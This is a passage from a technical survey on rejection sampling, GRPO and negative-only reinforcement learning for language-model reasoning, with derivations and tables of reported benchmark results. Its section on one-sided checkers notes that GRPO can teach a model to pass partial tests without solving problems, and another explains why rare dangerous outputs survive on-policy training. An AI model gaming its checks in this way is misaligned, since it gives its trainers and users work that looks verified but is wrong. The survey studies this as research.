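The idea of learning only from accepted answers goes back to expert iteration, a reinforcement learning method from 2017. STaR applied it to written reasoning in 2022, sampling one answer per problem and retraining from the original model in every round. When the model failed a problem, STaR gave it the correct answer and asked for reasoning that led to that answer. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (Yao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports that models often respond to such hints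 with faulty reasoning followed by the right answer. RAFT (2023) gives no hints, but a check on the final answer alone still accepts any reasoning that happens to reach it.

### How discarded answers lose probability

Suppose the trainer takes one step on each batch and then samples again, so that training is strictly on-policy. Give accepted answers a reward of 1 and rejected ones a reward of 0. The average update is then the policy gradient

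$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,r(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big], \qquad J = \sum_y r(y)\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

where $J$ is the probability that the model gives an acceptable answer. Rejected answers drop out of the average because their reward is zero. They can lose probability only because the total has to stay at one. For a single softmax, the average step moves the logit of answer $j$ by

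$$\Delta z_j = \eta\,p(j)\,(r_j - J)$$

Take the four answers from the earlier example and suppose that B and D are correct, so $J$ is 0.26.

| | A (wrong) | B (correct) | C (wrong) | D (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.600 | 0.250 | 0.140 | 0.010 |
| After one average step, $\eta = 1$ | 0.535 | 0.314 | 0.141 | 0.011 |
| Old model restricted to correct answers | 0 | 0.962 | 0 | 0.038 |

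Together the wrong answers fall from 0.74 to 0.68. C gains very slightly, although it is wrong, because A loses so much.

Giving wrong answers a reward of −1 instead of 0 changes the expected reward from $J$ to $2J - 1$, which doubles the gradient without changing its direction. So with unlimited samples and strictly on-policy training, penalizing wrong answers would teach the model nothing beyond what it learns from rewarding correct ones. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) states more generally that subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the average on-policy update unchanged. In practice, trainers draw only a few answers per prompt and often take several steps on each batch, and GRPO also rescales the rewards for each prompt. Any benefit from negative examples has to come from departures like these.

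### RAFT and GRPO on mathematics

Xiong and colleagues measured the benefit in April 2025. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct on Numina-Math, a collection of about 860,000 problems, sampling four answers to each of 1,024 prompts per iteration. They tested both RAFT and RAFT++, which adds the probability ratio and clipping that GRPO uses, so an accepted token stops contributing to the update once its ratio passes 1.2. *Reinforce* is the policy gradient with rewards of +1 and −1. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

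| Method | Wrong answers used | Qwen, 7B | LLaMA, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | None | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | None | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Reinforce | All | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | Those with a correct answer to the same prompt | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | Those with a correct answer to the same prompt | 56.4 | 28.5 |

RAFT++ achieved 99% of GRPO's improvement on Qwen and 95% on LLaMA without training on any wrong answers. The cap on the ratio was essential, since a version with the ratio but no cap did worse than plain RAFT.

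RAFT++ also learned faster than GRPO at first, but its progress slowed around iteration 100 and GRPO later overtook it. In both models, entropy fell much more steeply under RAFT++, and progress slowed once entropy had settled at a low level. Xiong and colleagues think the model had stopped producing varied attempts, which left few new answers to accept.

In a test on LLaMA, raising the cap from 1.2 to 1.28 kept entropy higher and improved RAFT++'s performance in the later stages of training. A higher cap mainly helps unlikely tokens. Under a cap of 1.2, a token's probability can rise from 0.01 only to 0.012 before the next batch, while a token at 0.9 is unaffected because its probability can't rise by 20%. Negative examples are therefore not the only way to preserve variety.

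### Prompts with only wrong answers

To find out why GRPO beats Reinforce, Xiong and colleagues removed certain kinds of prompts from Reinforce training on LLaMA. When all four answers to a prompt are wrong, Reinforce lowers the probability of all four without reinforcing any answer. Skipping these prompts raised the training reward considerably, while skipping prompts with only correct answers helped little. Reinforce-Rej skips both kinds, which kept entropy steadier and gave a slightly higher reward. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, added almost nothing.

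Xiong and colleagues suggest that prompts whose sampled answers are all wrong produce noisy and misleading gradients. A more specific reason, based on the softmax calculation, is that probability taken from four wrong answers goes mostly to other answers that were already likely, and on a problem this hard those are probably wrong too.

GRPO skips both kinds of prompt automatically because answers with identical rewards get coefficients of zero, and the paper concludes that this accounts for most of GRPO's advantage. One run is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. The variant that only subtracted each prompt's average reward also gave both kinds of prompt coefficients of zero, but it drifted further from the original model and earned no higher reward.

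Still, the scores show at most a small gain from training on wrong answers. Reinforce-Rej beat RAFT++ by 0.3 points on Qwen and 0.9 on LLaMA. Using every wrong answer made LLaMA worse than plain RAFT, which uses none. Yao and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the earlier study, found a similar pattern on five benchmarks. RAFT++ and GRPO tied at 49.1 on a 7-billion-parameter model, and GRPO led 38.1 to 36.4 on a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

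Wrong answers mattered more in a larger model. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, built a supervised method that uses them. If a share $q$ of the old model's answers to a prompt is correct, the old model is a mixture of a distribution over correct answers, $\pi^+$, and one over wrong answers, $\pi^-$. Rearranging the mixture gives

$$\pi^- = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}} - q\,\pi^+}{1-q}$$

The trained network represents $\pi^+$, so fitting the right-hand side to the wrong answers also improves the network. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rejection sampling averaged 48.3 over six benchmarks and NFT averaged 51.7. On Qwen2.5-32B, which started at 29.6, rejection sampling reached 52.8 and NFT reached 59.2, so training on accepted answers alone produced nearly four fifths of NFT's improvement.

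### Too many easy examples

The largest gap comes from a different task. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) trained *code verifiers*, models that read two to five candidate programs and, without running them, pick the one that passes every test. The trainer sampled 16 answers to each prompt. At 14 billion parameters, how they selected accepted answers greatly changed the result.

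| Training of the 14-billion-parameter verifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 32.1 |
| RAFT on all accepted answers | 51.2 |
| RAFT++ | 60.4 |
| RAFT on at most five accepted answers per prompt | 67.2 |
| GRPO, which also uses wrong answers | 80.5 |

Venkatkrishna and colleagues explain the first RAFT result as overfitting to easy examples. A prompt the model always gets right contributes 16 training examples, while one it gets right once in 16 attempts contributes one. The model therefore spends most of its training on problems it can already solve. Limiting each prompt to five examples reduces the imbalance from 16:1 to 5:1, and this change alone improved the result by 16 points.

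Even with the limit, GRPO stayed about 12 to 13 points ahead at all three model sizes. "Readable" in the next table means the reply ended in a verdict that software could extract.

| Parameters | RAFT accuracy | GRPO accuracy | RAFT readable | GRPO readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 32.3 | 44.4 | 73% | 99% |
| 7 billion | 52.7 | 65.1 | 85% | 93% |
| 14 billion | 67.2 | 80.5 | 97% | 96% |

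Learning from wrong answers accounts for only part of this gap. The GRPO runs also penalized badly formatted and overlong replies and included a KL term, while RAFT had none of these. On another 7-billion-parameter model, Olmo 3, the gap was only five points. It almost disappeared on a test of near-correct programs, where the 14-billion-parameter verifiers scored 65.2 and 66.8. At 14 billion parameters, RAFT also used about a third as much compute per training step.

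A verifier chooses from at most five options, so a guess is right about a third of the time. In mathematics, faulty reasoning seldom leads to the right number, so RAFT may have accepted far more of it here than in the mathematics experiments, although the study did not test this.

Yao and colleagues deal with the imbalance when they sample. Equal numbers of attempts favour easy prompts even without overfitting. With eight attempts each, a prompt that the model solves 90% of the time yields about seven accepted answers on average, and one that it solves 5% of the time yields 0.4. In two thirds of rounds the harder prompt yields nothing at all. They assign prompt $i$ a number of attempts

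$$n_i \;\propto\; \frac{G_i}{\sqrt{p_i + \alpha / p_i^{\,\beta-1}}}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of its answers that the trainer accepts and $G_i$ the typical size of the gradient from an accepted answer. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are settings. Harder prompts get more attempts, up to the point where $p_i$ is so low that the second term under the root takes over and the method gives up on the prompt. This raised RAFT++ on the smaller model from 36.4 to 39.6, above GRPO's 38.1. On the larger model the final score barely moved, though training converged faster. GRPO improved with the same sampling scheme too, to 40.4 on the smaller model.

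No sampling scheme helps with a problem that the model never solves, and GRPO doesn't learn from such a prompt either.

### Narrowing to what the model already says

Rejection sampling is meant to remove some entropy. In the four-answer example, restricting the old model to its correct answers cuts entropy from 0.97 to 0.16 while leaving B exactly 25 times as likely as D. Yao et al. and Chen et al. both treat this restricted distribution as the ideal target of each round.

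Actual training misses that target because it favours answers that were already common. After one average step in the example, B is 30 times as likely as D, up from 25. Sampling reduces variety further. Four attempts will include D in only 4% of rounds, so the fine-tuning data will usually contain B but not D.

Prompts with only correct answers also narrow the model. Suppose the model has two equally likely answers, both correct, and the trainer samples one and takes a step of size 1. That answer's probability rises from 50% to 73%, so it is more likely to be sampled and reinforced again in the next round, even though both answers earn the same reward. GRPO avoids this because it makes no update on a prompt with only correct answers.

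Measurements are consistent with this account. Chen and colleagues found that entropy tended to fall under rejection sampling at both model sizes and to rise under methods that also used wrong answers. Outside mathematics, *EAPO* (2026) compared positive-only and negative-only training of Qwen3-8B on open-ended questions. A judge model scored the positive-only answers higher, at 0.78 against 0.54, but they scored lower on word overlap and relevance. *EAPO* attributes the lower scores to a narrower range of outputs, though neither score measures variety directly.

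Negative examples don't fully prevent narrowing. In *Distributional Biases in Post-Training*, Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025) analysed a toy model in which reasoning moves through a tree of steps. A common path solves most versions of a problem, but some versions need a rare one. They proved that enough training drives the rare path's probability towards zero under RAFT, and also under Reinforce, PPO (an older relative of GRPO) and GRPO without a KL penalty. The model then fails on the versions that need the rare path. Skipping easy questions or adding a KL penalty helps keep rare paths. Bu and colleagues warn against applying the theorem directly to large models.

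### Why the output stays readable

Rejection sampling rarely produces the gibberish that gradient ascent does. Le Roux and colleagues attribute its stability to an upper limit on its objective, which the model reaches when it matches the distribution of accepted answers. A penalty on a fixed set of wrong answers has no such limit. They still prefer to keep the wrong answers, but they multiply each penalty by the answer's current probability divided by its probability when sampled, capped at one, so that the penalty shrinks as the answer becomes unlikely.

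Training on answers the model has just written also helps because, as Lambert puts it, updates then stay local to where the model already places probability. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared on-policy and offline training, each with and without negative examples. Both on-policy methods, GRPO and a policy gradient with rewards of 1 and 0, learned the new task with smaller KL shifts from the original model, and on-policy methods kept more of its earlier skills than offline methods did. So sampling from the current model protected those skills, and negative examples were not necessary.

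That protection has limits. In the experiments of Xiong and colleagues, RAFT++ moved away from its starting point faster than GRPO early in training. In those of Venkatkrishna and colleagues, the smallest code verifier failed to give a readable verdict in more than a quarter of its replies after RAFT. RAFT discards unreadable replies without penalizing them, whereas the GRPO runs penalized them. In the larger models, RAFT's reward stopped rising and sometimes fell, while GRPO's kept improving.

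### Bad outputs that never appear in the sample

If a model answers some request with dangerous instructions once in 100,000 replies, a trainer who samples 20 answers has a 0.02% chance of seeing the dangerous one. Le Roux and colleagues mention this rarity as a reason why on-policy penalties are safe, since outputs that are hardly ever sampled receive few destructive updates, but it also means that on-policy training can do very little about the dangerous answer.

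With rejection sampling, even happening to sample the dangerous reply changes almost nothing. The trainer discards it and trains on the other 19, which were already acceptable. In the single-softmax formula, if every other answer is acceptable, an average step of size 1 lowers the dangerous answer's probability by at most about 0.002% of its current value. Each step removes a smaller share as the answer becomes rarer, so halving its probability would take at least about 50,000 steps. Meanwhile, a service that receives this request a million times would give the dangerous answer about ten times.

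Red teams sometimes find such outputs by other means. Gradient ascent, NPO and DPO can train directly on the text, although the squeezing effect is worst when the penalized text is this unlikely. Rejection sampling cannot use the text, but the trainer can add the request to the training prompts and sample more answers to it. This works if a particular wording makes the dangerous answer common. If the answer stays rare under every wording the trainer tries, nearly all the samples will be acceptable, and the model will learn to repeat them.

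## Learning only from wrong answers in reinforcement learning

Rejection sampling trains a model on its correct answers and discards the wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues also tested the reverse, discarding the correct answers and penalizing the wrong ones. The models improved at mathematics about as much as with GRPO, even though plain gradient ascent on a forget set had made models produce gibberish.

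### Training on right and wrong answers separately

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a collection of competition problems. In each round the model wrote eight answers to each of 1,024 problems, and software checked the final results. The negative-only run trained only on wrong answers, each with a reward of −1, and the positive-only run trained only on correct ones, each with a reward of +1. Neither run had a KL penalty, because both did better without it. They also had to switch off the usual normalization of rewards, which turns identical rewards into zeros.

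They then sampled 256 answers to each test problem from the trained 7-billion-parameter models. The table gives pass@k on MATH and on AIME 2025, a harder American school competition. The last row shows results for a weighted mixture described below.

| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH, k = 1 | MATH, k = 16 | MATH, k = 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | AIME 2025, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 91.6 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
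| Positive-only | 74.1 | 86.2 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Negative-only | 75.7 | 92.4 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 90.6 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 76.6 | 92.4 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

On these two tests and a third, AMC23, the negative-only model beat the base model at nearly every k from 1 to 256. It tied on MATH at k = 128 and 256 and on AMC23 at k = 256, where there was almost no room left to improve. The positive-only model did well with one attempt but fell behind the base model for k above 8, and on MATH it was already behind at k = 4.

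The differences at large k on AIME are weaker evidence than they look. The competition has 30 problems, so 53.3% against 46.7% means 16 solved problems against 14. Neighbouring points on a pass@k curve also come from the same sampled answers, so leads at many values of k aren't independent evidence. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) introduces a test that allows for this and applies it to nine public models trained with verifiable rewards. Only one showed a gain over its base model at small k and a real loss at large k, and it did so narrowly. Yang adds that a limit on answer length can create, hide or reverse such a crossover. The positive-only model's loss on MATH is large enough to take seriously, but the smaller gaps between negative-only training and GRPO may not be.

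Zhu and colleagues trained and tested Qwen3-4B without its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. On MATH, the model scored 94.0 at pass@1 and 98.0 at pass@64 after negative-only training, compared with 93.9 and 98.2 after GRPO. The original model scores 94.5 and 97.8 with thinking switched on, so both methods mostly gave the model access to an ability it already had. Positive-only training failed to do this and lowered pass@k on MATH and AMC23.

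### Rare answers rarely get penalized

In this experiment the model wrote the answers itself, so training penalized each wrong answer about as often as the model gave it. The four-answer example, in which A to D have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.14 and 0.01, shows how much difference this makes.

Suppose D is the only wrong answer. A trainer with a fixed list of bad answers can penalize D at every step, and five such steps pushed A's probability to 0.98. A trainer who samples from the model draws D only once in a hundred answers, so the average step is a hundredth as large. After five average steps, A's probability is about 0.605 and D's is 0.009. B and C lose little probability, but D's has hardly changed either.

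Now suppose A is the only wrong answer. The model gives it 60% of the time, and one average step of size 1 lowers its probability from 0.60 to 0.51. B gains 6.4 of those nine percentage points, C gains 2.5 and D gains 0.1. The freed probability goes mostly to answers that were already likely, and in this case they are all correct. Zhu and colleagues describe this as redistribution guided by the model's prior beliefs.

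The penalty also fades without any change to the loss, because a model that stops making a mistake stops producing examples of it to train on. Once the probability of A has fallen to 0.05, an average step lowers its logit by less than 0.05. If the trainer kept taking A from a fixed list, each step would still lower the logit by 0.95.

The penalty applies to every part of a wrong solution, including any correct algebra, but it hardly changes the probabilities of tokens the model was nearly certain of. Zhu and colleagues contrast this with an entropy bonus, a common way of keeping outputs varied. An entropy bonus lowers the probabilities of the model's most confident tokens the most, including correct ones, and raises the probabilities of implausible tokens.

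None of this helps if the next most likely answers are wrong too. If A and C are both wrong, a single penalty on C raises the probability of A from 0.60 to 0.74. This does no lasting harm in the example. The model gives A four times as often as C, so the trainer penalizes A four times as often. On average, a step lowers the probability of A and raises that of B, a correct answer.

### Why positive-only training gives a different model

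That average step is exactly the one that rejection sampling takes, although rejection sampling uses only the correct answers. Rewards of 0 and −1 differ from rewards of 1 and 0 only by a constant, which leaves the average on-policy update unchanged. For any constant reward $b$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\,b\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\,\big] = b\sum_y \nabla\pi(y) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

*On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives this derivation. The gap in the results must therefore come from how real training differs from the case of unlimited samples and a single update per batch.

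One departure is the small number of samples. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, treat each complete answer as one option in a softmax. If the sampled answers have coefficients $A_j$ that add up to $C$, the logit of answer $j$ changes by

$$\Delta z_j = \eta\,\big(A_j - C\,p(j)\big)$$

with $A_j = 0$ for answers that did not come up. Suppose two of eight answers are correct. Then $C$ is +2 in positive-only training, −6 in negative-only training and 0 in GRPO. Positive-only training lowers the logit of every answer missing from the sample, negative-only training raises it, and GRPO leaves it alone.

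As in rejection sampling, a rare correct solution is usually missing from the sample, and positive-only training then tends to lower its probability slightly. When the solution is sampled, it gets a large boost that offsets these losses on average, but the model's probabilities may narrow before that happens. *e3* (2025) proves a related theorem for a simplified model. When the correct answer is unlikely, penalizing a likely wrong answer raises entropy by moving probability to less common answers, whereas without the penalty entropy can stay unchanged.

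Like rejection sampling, positive-only training keeps narrowing the model on problems it always solves, while negative-only training makes no update on them. Consistent with this, the negative-only model's entropy on test problems stayed close to the base model's throughout training, while the positive-only model's dropped quickly. GRPO was in between.

A second departure is the reuse of samples. Zhu and colleagues took several updates on each batch, so the later ones used slightly stale answers, and Le Roux and colleagues show that a constant shift in the rewards does change an off-policy update. (The published loss also divides by the length of each answer. This gives positive-only training an extra push towards short answers.)

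An older experiment suggests that the effect also occurs outside language models. In *Beyond variance reduction* (2020), a simple learner moves around a five-by-five grid with a nearby goal worth 0.8 and a more distant one worth 1. Subtracting a larger constant from the reward, which makes more outcomes count as bad, made the learner more likely to settle on the better goal. With negative constants, it learned faster but sometimes got stuck on the worse goal. However, a very large constant adds noise and lowers performance.

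*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) compares the part of the gradient that comes from wrong answers with the part that comes from correct ones. The two parts were similar in size, but the part from wrong answers was closer in direction to the full gradient, at an average angle of 28 degrees compared with 40.5 degrees for the part from correct answers. The paper concludes that learning on complex tasks depends more on correcting errors than on reinforcing successes. This conclusion goes beyond the measurement, because the angles show how closely each part aligns with the full gradient, not how much it improves the answers.

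### A small reward for correct answers

Zhu and colleagues report that performance declines noticeably after hundreds of gradient steps of negative-only training. Their remedy, *Weighted-REINFORCE*, penalizes wrong answers at full strength and rewards correct ones at a tenth of that strength. Its performance did not decline in their longer runs. It matched the best pass@1 on MATH, and on AIME 2025 it had the best or equal best pass@k for every k above 1. They also suggest using negative-only training as a warm-up before ordinary reinforcement learning.

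Yu and colleagues made much the same change to GRPO by dividing the coefficients of correct answers by ten. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this gave better pass@k than GRPO on MATH, AMC23 and AIME 2025, and kept the model level with the base model at k = 256. Multiplying the coefficients by ten made entropy fall fastest and hurt pass@k at large k. The benefit doesn't come from higher entropy alone, because when they raised entropy by a comparable amount without regard to which answers were right, the model got worse and began to repeat itself.

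The small reward does not reliably prevent instability, however. Yu and colleagues found that their version could become unstable late in training, when confident wrong answers displaced correct ones. *NGRPO* (2025) reports collapse under the same weights that Zhu and colleagues used, −1 and +0.1, and links it to problems where every sampled answer is wrong, so there is no correct answer to reward.

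### Models that needed both kinds of answer

In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the split on three models with a different set of mathematics problems. For comparison, they used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that lets the probability of unlikely tokens rise further in one batch and skips problems whose answers are all correct or all incorrect.

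| Model | Positive-only | Negative-only | Both (DAPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Improved | Improved | Improved most |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Guessed answers without reasoning | No steady progress, garbled text | Improved |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Got worse | Got worse | Improved |

The results in the first row match those of Zhu and colleagues, except that negative-only training merely equalled DAPO at pass@32. The third model is *distilled*, meaning it had already learned to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning. Training on either kind of answer alone made it progressively worse, though it scored better on new problems after negative-only training than after positive-only training.

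Negative-only training can fail even on a model's own answers, as it did with Qwen3-8B-Base. According to Tang and colleagues, the penalties kept moving probability away from likely tokens until irrelevant ones became common enough to spoil the text. This undermines another of their measurements, which counts word sequences that a model has never produced before as a sign of discovery. Negative-only training scores highest on it, but garbled text also contains many new sequences.

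Tang and colleagues split each batch of 512 into groups of 32 and so made 16 updates per batch, while Zhu and colleagues made about four. This matters for the frequency argument because, by the sixteenth update, the model may have become much less likely to give an answer that training is still penalizing. Tang and colleagues also trained for 300 steps, long enough for the decline that Zhu and colleagues had noticed to appear. Neither difference explains why positive-only training harmed the distilled model, so the particular model matters as well.

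Their tests on individual tokens support the softmax analysis. They changed the penalty on a fifth of the tokens in each wrong answer. A stronger penalty on the most likely tokens raised entropy, and a stronger penalty on the least likely ones lowered it, which matches the contrast between penalizing A and penalizing D.

Tang and colleagues got the best results on new problems when correct answers had half the weight of wrong ones. Weighted-REINFORCE gives correct answers only a tenth of the weight, but they still found it slightly better than DAPO on all three models, by 0.8 to 1.2 points on average. For every method, they reported the checkpoint with the highest average score on the test benchmarks, so their results don't show whether performance declined later.

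Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer a more general explanation in *Mirage or Method?*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and logic puzzles, using pass@k before training to measure each model's initial ability on a task. Negative-only training helped mainly on tasks where the model was already strong. On other tasks, it kept entropy stable but did not reliably improve accuracy. Ordinary reinforcement learning worked on unfamiliar tasks too, raising Qwen's score on one set of puzzles from 1.5% to 42.6%.

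This would be expected if the probability taken from a wrong answer goes to other answers according to the model's prior. When a model half knows how to solve a problem, correct solutions are among its likely alternatives and gain some of that probability, but when it doesn't know the subject, most of the alternatives are other mistakes.

Qwen's strength in mathematics may come partly from having seen test problems during training. When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B the first 80% of a problem from a standard sample of MATH, it reproduced the rest word for word 40% of the time, compared with 18% for Llama. They don't think memorization is the main cause, because they found similar effects on two kinds of puzzle that showed no sign of leakage. But most of the evidence for negative-only training still comes from Qwen models and mathematics, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge.

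### Which wrong answers teach the most

On-policy training uses whatever mistakes the model makes, but researchers can also choose which mistakes to use. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) trains a second copy of a model on incorrect answers, then scores each candidate answer by comparing its likelihood under the two copies. Plausible but false answers worked best, though even irrelevant ones from a different dataset raised accuracy on science questions to 70%, above ordinary supervised fine-tuning. This method never trains a model to lower an answer's probability, so the result shows that wrong answers contain useful information but doesn't establish whether penalizing them is safe.

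Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, trained a model to write convincing solutions with wrong final answers. They then used DPO to train models that had already been through reinforcement learning, with the wrong solutions as the rejected answers and each model's own correct solutions as the preferred ones. The table gives average scores on seven benchmarks.

| Rejected answers used in DPO | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
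|---|---|---|---|
| None (reinforcement learning only) | 39.4 | 32.1 | 24.5 |
| Wrong answers from ordinary sampling | 38.9 | 28.3 | 24.0 |
| Plausible wrong answers | 39.9 | 32.7 | 24.8 |

Plausible wrong answers were the only kind that helped all three models, though the gains were only 0.2 to 0.6 points. Ordinary wrong answers made every model worse, which is the stronger result. In a separate test, Di and colleagues stopped requiring the generated solutions to be wrong, so training could also penalize correct answers. The average score of an otherwise untrained Qwen2.5-7B on the mathematics benchmarks then fell from 33.3 to 27.0.

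Penalizing plausible mistakes is risky because they share many steps with correct solutions. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that penalties on wrong answers in GRPO can lower the probability of correct ones, or keep it from rising much. The paper proposes weakening the penalty on the tokens where it most harms correct answers, which improved GRPO on mathematics for models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Selective penalties may therefore matter most for the most instructive wrong answers.

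### Checkers that can only find failures

The mathematics experiments all assume a checker that recognizes correct answers, but many real checkers recognize only some wrong ones. For example, a program that fails a test has a bug, but passing two tests doesn't prove a program correct. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) calls this *one-sided verifiability* and measures three such checkers on answers Qwen3-4B gave before training.

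| Task and checker | Rejected answers that were wrong | Accepted answers that were wrong | Wrong answers that the checker caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests, public tests | 100% | 20.7% | 91.3% |
| ZebraLogic puzzles, format and basic rules | 100% | 73.0% | 34.8% |
| OlympiadBench mathematics, the model checks itself | 95.8% | 46.3% | 12.5% |

In the last case, the instructions tell the model to look for a specific error that changes the final answer and to accept the solution if unsure. All three checkers are reliable when they reject an answer, but not when they accept one. GRPO rewards accepted answers anyway, so it can teach a model to pass the checks without solving the problem. After GRPO training on CodeContests, a larger share of the programs that passed the public tests were wrong.

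Their method, *negative-only policy optimization* (NOPO), never rewards an accepted answer. For each problem the model writes $G$ answers, of which the checker accepts $c$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NOPO}} = \frac{c}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i\,:\,\text{rejected}} \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}}(x, y_i)$$

averaged over problems. Each rejected answer gets the NPO loss from unlearning, with the model from before training as the reference. On a long program, the penalty therefore fades after only a small change in each token.

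The factor $c/G$ is new. It makes the weight zero when the checker rejects every answer to a problem, because there is then no sign that the model can produce a better one. The following table shows the total weight on the penalties for a problem with 16 answers, before any fading.

| Rejected answers out of 16 | Total weight, plain NPO | Total weight, NOPO |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 0 |
| 12 | 12 | 3 |
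| 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |

Plain NPO changes the model most on problems it can't solve, whereas NOPO changes it most on problems where about half the answers are accepted. NOPO's weighting is consistent with Xiong and colleagues' finding that skipping problems with only wrong answers improved training. Only the number of accepted answers affects NOPO's loss, so the method doesn't assume that any particular answer is correct.

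### More problems solved, but not on the first try

Xu and colleagues compared the methods on three programming benchmarks, the logic puzzles, and the mathematics problems. They used complete checkers for the final scores. For Qwen3-4B, average pass@16 was 52.9 with NOPO, 50.7 with Weighted-REINFORCE, 48.9 with GRPO, and 46.9 for the base model. They also varied the number of attempts on two of the programming benchmarks.

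| Qwen3-4B | CodeContests, k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 512 | LiveCodeBench, k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 25.0 | 41.2 | 51.1 | 26.0 | 34.4 | 42.3 |
| GRPO | 37.2 | 43.8 | 48.5 | 29.4 | 36.2 | 41.7 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 22.4 | 47.6 | 63.6 | 26.2 | 38.5 | 48.6 |
| NOPO | 26.9 | 50.5 | 67.0 | 25.3 | 39.6 | 50.9 |

NOPO hardly changed the model's first attempt. At k = 1, it was slightly worse than the base model on LiveCodeBench and trailed GRPO by ten points on CodeContests. NOPO has an advantage when a user can draw many answers and pick out the right one. A partial checker can't do that reliably, so a user who has only the public tests would see less benefit than was measured at k = 512. In the mathematics experiment, by contrast, negative-only training raised pass@1 on MATH by more than 12 points.

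The main comparison tested each model on the same problems used to train it, although training used only the partial checks. The transfer results are therefore more convincing. After training on CodeContests, NOPO averaged 29.5 at pass@16 on three other programming benchmarks, compared with 23.7 for the base model. GRPO averaged 23.3, so its training on the public tests was of little use on those benchmarks.

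With 512 attempts per problem, the NOPO model solved 120 of the 122 CodeContests problems that the base model had solved, and 40 more. Xu and colleagues interpret this as a real expansion of the model's abilities. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) analyzes a simplified model in which training reweights strategies shared between problems. It proves that once the strategies have specialized, any update that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on some problem. NOPO's small loss is consistent with this result, and NOPO had raised pass@1 by less than two points.

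The sampling rule may account for part of the expansion. At each position, the software chose only among the model's 20 most likely tokens, and only as many of those as were needed to reach 80% of the total probability. In the four-answer example, this rule allows only A and B. Training that flattens the distribution lets more options through, so the base model might solve some of the 40 problems under a looser rule. The answers penalized in training were sampled under the same rule, which further protected unlikely tokens from penalties.

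The tests against plain NPO show which part of the method matters. The table's first two columns are for Qwen3-4B models trained on TACO, a programming benchmark, and the last is for Qwen3-8B models. All scores are pass@16.

| Method | TACO | Three other programming benchmarks | All five benchmarks, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty of −1 | 18.4 | 38.7 | – |
| Plain NPO | 17.8 | 38.5 | 49.4 |
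| NOPO | 19.5 | 41.4 | 52.1 |

NPO's fading penalty did no better than a fixed one, and results improved when the group weight was added. Fading was essential on TOFU, where training repeatedly used the same fixed texts. On-policy sampling already penalizes an answer less often as the model produces it less, so the NPO loss may matter less here. Xu and colleagues did not report results for the group weight with a fixed penalty, so it's unclear whether NOPO needs the NPO loss.

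NOPO also depends on a checker that catches enough mistakes. It beat GRPO by 3 to 7 points in the programming and logic tests. In mathematics, where the models caught only about a tenth of their own wrong answers, it gained 0.9 points on the smaller model and lost 0.5 on the larger one.

Xu and colleagues say the main limitation is that a penalty identifies what to avoid but not where the probability should go instead. The group weight makes training more cautious but does not provide this missing information. Their runs lasted at most 150 steps. Entropy could grow out of control in longer runs dominated by penalties, so they tested the last checkpoint saved before that happened. The scores therefore depend on monitoring entropy and stopping training in time.

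## Reinforcement learning runs that collapse under negative updates

When a model trains on its own fresh answers, it is penalized for a mistake only as often as it makes that mistake, which helps protect it from collapse. This protection weakens when the trainer reuses old answers, when penalties far outweigh rewards, or when wrong answers contain many correct steps. The model can then improve for a hundred steps or more before it starts producing gibberish.

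### Penalties on stale answers

Trainers usually update the model several times on each batch of answers. By the last update, the model may be much more or much less likely to give some of those answers than when it wrote them.

Suppose the four answers A, B, C and D have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.14 and 0.01, and that B and D are correct. The trainer samples a large batch, of which 60% is A and 14% is C, and penalizes only these wrong answers. After some updates, the model rarely gives A, but C has become its most likely answer, perhaps because training on other prompts has affected this one. The table shows the effect of one more average step of size 1.

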